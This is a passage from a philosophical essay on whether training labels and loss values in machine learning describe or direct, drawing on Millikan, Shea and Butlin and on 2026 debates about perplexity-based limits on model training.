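It is less clear what a label prescribes. Suppose that in ten texts the words "She poured a cup of" lead to "tea" eight times and "coffee" twice. The loss on any single label is lowest when the model gives that label's word a probability of 1. But as with the ten X-rays, the average loss is lowest at 0.8 for "tea" and 0.2 for "coffee". Either each label prescribes only a higher probability for its own word, or only the collection prescribes the probabilities. The second option seems to describe the aim of training better, but the first fits a single update better, since each update raises the probability of one word.

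A label can also come from another model. A small model often learns by copying a larger one, called its teacher. Suppose the teacher gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog" for a picture of a dog. This label is correct if the aim is to copy the teacher exactly, because it accurately describes the teacher's output, but it is misleading if the aim is to recognise animals. The update is the same either way, so the aim affects whether the label counts as a mistaken description, but not which output the small model is trained towards.

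The risk is greater when a model supplies its own labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used a model's most common answer to each problem as the label for further training. The model improved for a while and then got rapidly worse. Before the decline, the labels grew steadily less accurate, because training on wrong answers made the model more likely to repeat them. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable. All the labels, including the wrong ones, correctly described the model's most common answers, so that can't explain why training succeeds or fails. Whether the labels matched the right answers does explain it, which is a good reason to say that they describe the right answers and are sometimes false.

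Human preferences provide a different kind of label. To train a chatbot, a company may show people two replies and record which they prefer. It then trains a separate network, called a reward model, to give the preferred reply a higher score. If the model gives 1.0 to the preferred reply and 0.5 to the other, a standard formula converts the difference into a probability of 0.62 that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47.

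The preference label records which of two replies somebody chose, and it trains the reward model to score that reply higher. It doesn't set a target for either score, since adding 10 to both would leave the loss unchanged, and it doesn't specify what the chatbot should write. When the chatbot later trains on the reward model's scores, the feedback only evaluates the replies it produces, and the best possible reply may be one that nobody has compared with another. So the proposal that labels supply the target works for labels that are themselves answers, but not for preferences, which only rank answers that have already been written.

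### Targets for hidden layers

Even when the label is an answer, it sets a target only for the network's output. Most networks have hidden layers between input and output, and no label specifies what those layers should compute.

Take a network with two weights in a row. The first multiplies the input by 1, and the second multiplies the result by 1.5. With an input of 2, the hidden value is 2 and the output is 3. If the label is 6, the residual is −3.

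Backpropagation passes a derivative back to the hidden layer, in this case 2 × (−3) × 1.5 = −9. If the hidden value rose, the loss would therefore fall, initially at a rate of 9 per unit. The derivative doesn't specify what the hidden value should be.

Target propagation is a less common method that does compute a target for the hidden value. It works backward from the label, undoing the second multiplication to get a target of 6 / 1.5 = 4. The program can then train the first weight separately, with 4 as the label. The hidden value is 2 too low, and raising the first weight from 1 to 2 corrects it, which makes the output exactly 6.

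In larger networks, a program can rarely undo a layer exactly, so it usually trains another network to approximate the inverse. If that network gave a target of 5 instead of 4, the hidden layer could reach it and the output would still be wrong, at 7.5. The target also goes out of date when the second weight changes. If that weight were 2, a hidden value of 4 would give an output of 8.

The 4 is a better example of a pure directive than any label, because its only use is to bring the hidden value to 4 and it doesn't describe the input. If the program has undone the later layer incorrectly, the 4 can be a bad target, but it is then unwise rather than false, like an order based on a false map.

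A backpropagated derivative gives a direction and a rate, but not a target for the hidden layer. With a step size of 0.1, the derivative of −9 would move the hidden value from 2 to 2.9. With a step size of 0.2, it would move it to 3.8. Nobody wants the hidden value to stay at either number. In a network that learns by backpropagation, the label is the only explicit target, and the hidden layers can end up computing anything that helps the output match it.

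## Whose function would a directive loss value serve?

On both Millikan's and Shea's accounts, a number can direct something only if it serves a function. Training programs did not evolve by natural selection, so if a loss of 16 directs anything, that function has to come from the engineer who wrote the code, from people copying code that works, or from the training run itself.

### Where the function could come from

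On Shea's account, a system can get a task function from design alone, provided that it robustly produces the intended outcome. For example, an engineer could build a robot that finds a power source from any starting point and uses the energy to blow itself up. Neither learning nor survival would stabilise that behaviour, but it would still be the robot's task function.

The one-weight training program also has a task function, which is to bring the network's output to the label. It approaches w = 3 from a starting weight of 8 or −20, and returns toward 3 if a fault changes w to 10 halfway through. A programmer wrote it to do this. The function belongs to the whole program, and a number inside the program shares in it only by contributing to it, which the loss value in plain gradient descent doesn't do.

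Shea also accepts that people can give a representation its content directly, as when a database represents what its programmer intends it to. An engineer could therefore decree that 16 means "output 6". But the engineer could decree the same of the step size or the name of a file, and the decree would explain nothing about how training works.

Most programmers don't write their own loss functions. They call a library or copy a few lines from a tutorial, and those lines are still in use because they worked for other people. This fits Millikan's definition of a proper function, and Shea also counts cultural transmission as a way of acquiring functions. The code therefore has a function even when a student copies it without knowing what squared error is.

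What did past copies do that explains the copying? People kept using squared error largely because its gradients led to good models. They kept the line that prints the loss after each pass through the data because it let them see how training was going. Only the printing line owes its popularity to the loss value, so in plain gradient descent this history gives the value the job of informing people. (Where a method does use loss values to change the weights, as evolution strategies do, people copy it partly for what those values do in training.)

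The training run is a less promising source. According to Butlin, learning gives something a function by preserving it because of its effects, and training preserves combinations of weights. In the one-weight example, the run could give w the function of turning 2 into 6. It doesn't give a function to the code that computes the loss, because that code stays the same at every step, however well the model performs.

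### A program nobody wrote

If functions depend on history, an exact duplicate with no history should have no function. Philosophers usually discuss this using swampman, a perfect replica of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. An electrical fault could similarly leave a perfect replica of the one-weight training program in a computer's memory, including the input 2 and the label 6. The replica would compute a loss of 16, raise w to 1.8 and keep moving it towards 3.

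Shea would say that nothing in this replica has a function yet. His argument uses two imaginary swamp creatures. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser reliably reaches a little too far out, so the objects glance off its hand. A small accidental change could turn Catcher into Misser, and without a history, nothing would settle whether the creature had begun to fail at catching or to succeed at missing.

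The program raises the same puzzle. If a stray bit reverses the sign of the update, w moves away from 3. That is a bug if somebody wrote the program, but in the replica, which nobody wrote, it is only different behaviour, so there is no success or failure that a correct or incorrect representation could explain.

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a conversation with Steve and John, Ramana objects to this because a swamp heart still pumps. Evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but Ramana wants to know what about the object makes pumping its function.

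John suggests that something is well described as having a purpose if its shortest description presents it as the solution to an optimization problem. This test ignores history, so pieces of driftwood that happen to wash up in one pile and fit together into a sphere would pass. The weights of a network trained to play Go would very probably pass too, because specifying the network's structure and its loss takes much less space than listing every weight.

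This test would suit anyone who thinks that a loss function represents a goal, since the loss function appears in the best description of the network. But the test is very easy to pass because, as John points out, physics itself can be written as an optimization problem. He therefore counts only the extra compression that a purpose provides, given what the describer already knows. Steve replies that this makes function depend on who is describing. In any case, the test doesn't support the claim that a loss value is directive, because the short description includes the rule but no number like 16.

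History seems the better guide to whether something has gone wrong, which is what a theory of misrepresentation needs. The philosopher David Papineau plays down swamp cases because they don't actually occur. That reply is weaker for software, since a search that writes short programs at random could produce gradient descent. Once the search keeps that program because it fits the data well, or a person finds and uses it, the program has a history like any other tool's.

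Shea thinks that swamp creatures would soon acquire functions by learning, even without a user. The replica's weight also changes in response to feedback, so perhaps w acquires a function before the program that adjusts it has one. But Butlin observes that in all real cases learning is itself a product of selection or design, so it has a function of its own. The replica's updating has none. If it still counted as learning, the replica with the reversed sign would be learning too, and would succeed by driving w away from 3. It seems safer to say that neither the program nor the weight has a function until somebody uses it.

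### People who read the number

People are the most obvious users of loss values. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a language model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, was replying to a proposal to use loss for another purpose.

The proposal came from Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at its rival OpenAI. In November 2026, he argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token (a word or a piece of one). A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain of the next token as it would be of a coin toss.

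OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the losses below for GPT-3.5 and for the start of mathematical discovery. The last row is Pachocki's forecast.

| | average loss per token | perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
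| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 |

These figures are reports, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) treat them that way in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, where they calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

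Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Holding back can put a developer at a disadvantage. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief reports.

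Suppose that the companies settled on 0.70 as the minimum loss. The figure would then be an instruction, and following it would work against training, because gradient descent pushes the loss down. A company whose new model reached 0.69 would have broken the agreement even though the training had gone well.

So people can give a loss figure a directive function, and they can choose whether it calls for a higher or lower loss. But the directive is the level they agree on, and the measured loss is still only a description. Flooding works the same way, except that the training code, rather than a person, compares the loss with the level. If the agreed minimum is 0.70 and the measured loss is 0.69, a company can't correct the breach by rewriting the minimum.

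The limit also depends on the loss being a good description of what people are worried about. Kaplan argues that the loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it is measured before reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same loss of about 0.904 but scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found something similar in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those of equal perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of all such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

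Different companies' losses are also hard to compare. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.70. The one that splits it into 1,250 has an average of 0.56 and seems to be far past the limit. Veličković (2026) warns against trusting perplexity blindly even for choosing between models, its ordinary use.

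Turning a loss value from a report into a limit could make it a poorer guide to how capable a model is. Kaplan expects that companies forbidden to lower their pretraining loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. They would still be following the limit, just as a network that learns to output "cat" for a mislabelled dog follows its label.

### The program that does the training

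Nobody watches most training steps, so if a loss value directs anything during those steps, it must direct the training program. That might require the program to have goals, and Butlin's account of goals suggests that the program has none.

Butlin begins with a theory of agency from the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this theory, a system acts when an internal state causes its behaviour and the system learned that behaviour partly because the state correlates with some feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is an example. But the image classifier AlexNet also meets these conditions, because training gives it patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas and cause the output "panda". Butlin thinks AlexNet plainly isn't pursuing anything, so Dretske's theory must be too broad.

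What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to instrumental value. Its answer to one picture makes no difference to which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows. A system trained by reinforcement learning can. Suppose that an agent in room A can take a reward of 1 and finish, or walk to room B for no reward and collect 10 there. Once it has learned what room B is worth, the temporal-difference error for walking is

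0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

Repeated errors like this raise the agent's estimate for walking above 1, and it learns to pass up the immediate reward. It now walks because of what walking leads to, and Butlin takes that to be what having a goal involves. AlexNet, by contrast, only has the function of classifying pictures, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

This has some odd consequences. Butlin holds that a network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's every move has no goals, even though it behaves exactly as the agent does. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goals either. One that has had reinforcement learning on whole answers plausibly does, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the complete answer. Anyone unconvinced by Shea's argument about swamp creatures will dislike Butlin's conclusion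 about the copying network, since it also depends entirely on the system's history.

The training program is a mixed case. Each change it makes to a weight affects the output and the next gradient it receives. But it didn't learn to make those changes. The programmer fixed the update rule, and the program applies it the same way at every step, without taking account of a change's later effects. By Butlin's standard it has functions but no goals, even when it produces an agent that does have goals.

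Hubinger and colleagues would describe the same program as an optimizer with an objective. The disagreement is partly about words, since Butlin says he is describing only one of several things people mean by "goal". It matters less for directive content than it may seem, because Shea requires a task function, which the program has by design. The gradient can therefore direct a change in a weight even if the program has no goal.

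A learned update rule is a more interesting case. Researchers can train the rule by scoring it on how low the loss is after many steps, and it might then learn to accept a higher loss now for a lower one later. If such a rule took the current loss as an input, a part of the training system that plausibly had a goal would be using the loss value.

### The network being trained

The network has the weakest claim to be the user, because it normally never receives the loss.

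One of Butlin's examples, DQN, shows how easy it is to confuse being changed by a score with reading one. DQN learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, with the picture on the screen as its input and the change in the game's score as its reward. In a game that displays the score, the score therefore reaches the system in two ways. The reward leads to changes in the network's weights, while the displayed digits are part of the input, which the network may or may not learn to use. After training stops, the reward has no further effect, but the digits still appear in the input.

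Language models can read scores more directly, because a user can type them into the prompt. Suppose a user lists three advertising slogans with scores of 40, 55 and 70, and asks for one that would score higher. No weights change while the model answers. If the model imitates the best slogan, the scores have helped it, which they can do only if they are correct. Swapping the 40 and the 70 would make it imitate the worst slogan instead. The scores are therefore descriptions by Millikan's test.

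The scores in the prompt don't seem to be directives. The request for a higher score directs the model, and if the prompt asked for a lower score, as in golf, the same three numbers would steer the model the other way. Even with no request, a model that imitated the slogan with 70 would be relying on what it had learned from text in which high scores are usually good. The purpose comes from the person who wrote the prompt or from the model's earlier training. The same would be true of a loss value pasted into a prompt, but a loss value has a very different role during training.

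### How far is a directive from a goal?

A motor command directs an arm to rise, but nobody would call the command a goal in the sense in which finishing a degree is a goal. Shea describes four ways in which a system that uses directives can be more sophisticated than the simplest ones:

1. It has some representations that only describe and others that only direct.
2. It keeps track of whether it has fulfilled a directive, by comparing the directive with a description of the same condition.
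3. It can use the same representation in either role. You can believe that the window is shut, and you can also want it to be shut.
4. It can weigh directives that conflict and decide which to act on.

Shea doesn't think any of these is necessary for directive content, but they show how much a bare directive lacks. Training programs have more of what it lacks than one might expect.

Flooding has separate descriptive and directive numbers and compares them. Something like the third ability appears when a program uses a model's own most common answer as the label for further training, because an output becomes a target. Shea's animal example is a rat that has often seen a light come on with food. It will learn to do things that turn on the light, even when no food follows. The rat makes this switch itself, but in the training program a programmer has to arrange it.

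The fourth ability is harder to find. Two training examples that fit best at w = 3 and w = 4 pull against each other, and a programmer can make one pull harder by giving it a larger class weight. But an animal with water to its left and food to its right has to pick one, whereas gradient descent settles at w = 3.2, which fits neither label.

So a system can have several of these abilities in a rudimentary form and still fall well short of a person with a plan. The list doesn't include a point at which directives become goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) would say that there is no such point. They argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behavior or from its internals.

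Their argument about behaviour begins with a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. Under one proposed measure, the mouse is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it is trying to get the cheese. But those movements could mean that it is after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The one-weight program's behaviour is just as ambiguous, since it fits the goals of lowering the loss, outputting 6 and setting w to 3.

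To test whether goals can be found inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. Neither this classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

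That is a lot to conclude from this experiment. Suppose two networks each multiply their input by two weights in a row, 1 and 3 in one network and 2 and 1.5 in the other. Both turn 2 into 6, because both pairs of weights have a product of 3. A classifier that didn't learn to multiply the weights would miss this shared property, even though the property is objective. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the limits of their classifiers might explain the result. On Butlin's view, networks like those in the experiment have functions but no goals, so there were no goals for the classifiers to find.

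Historical theories also imply that examining a system's internals will sometimes fail to reveal its goals. A perfect forgery of a banknote looks exactly like the real thing, but there is still a fact about who printed it. Likewise, if Shea and Butlin are right, a program can have a function that its replica lacks, and this difference would be a matter of fact even though inspecting the two programs could never reveal it.

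Rajcic and Søgaard's question about the cheese is harder to answer with history. People have kept using squared error because the resulting models fit their labels, do well on new data, and are useful or profitable. Shea would pick whichever effect contributed most directly to its continued use, just as he picks getting the grape over moving the arm when a monkey reaches for a grape. For a loss function, that effect is probably good performance on new data. But another engineer may use the same code only to test whether a network can memorise random labels, and then the code's only purpose is to fit those labels perfectly.
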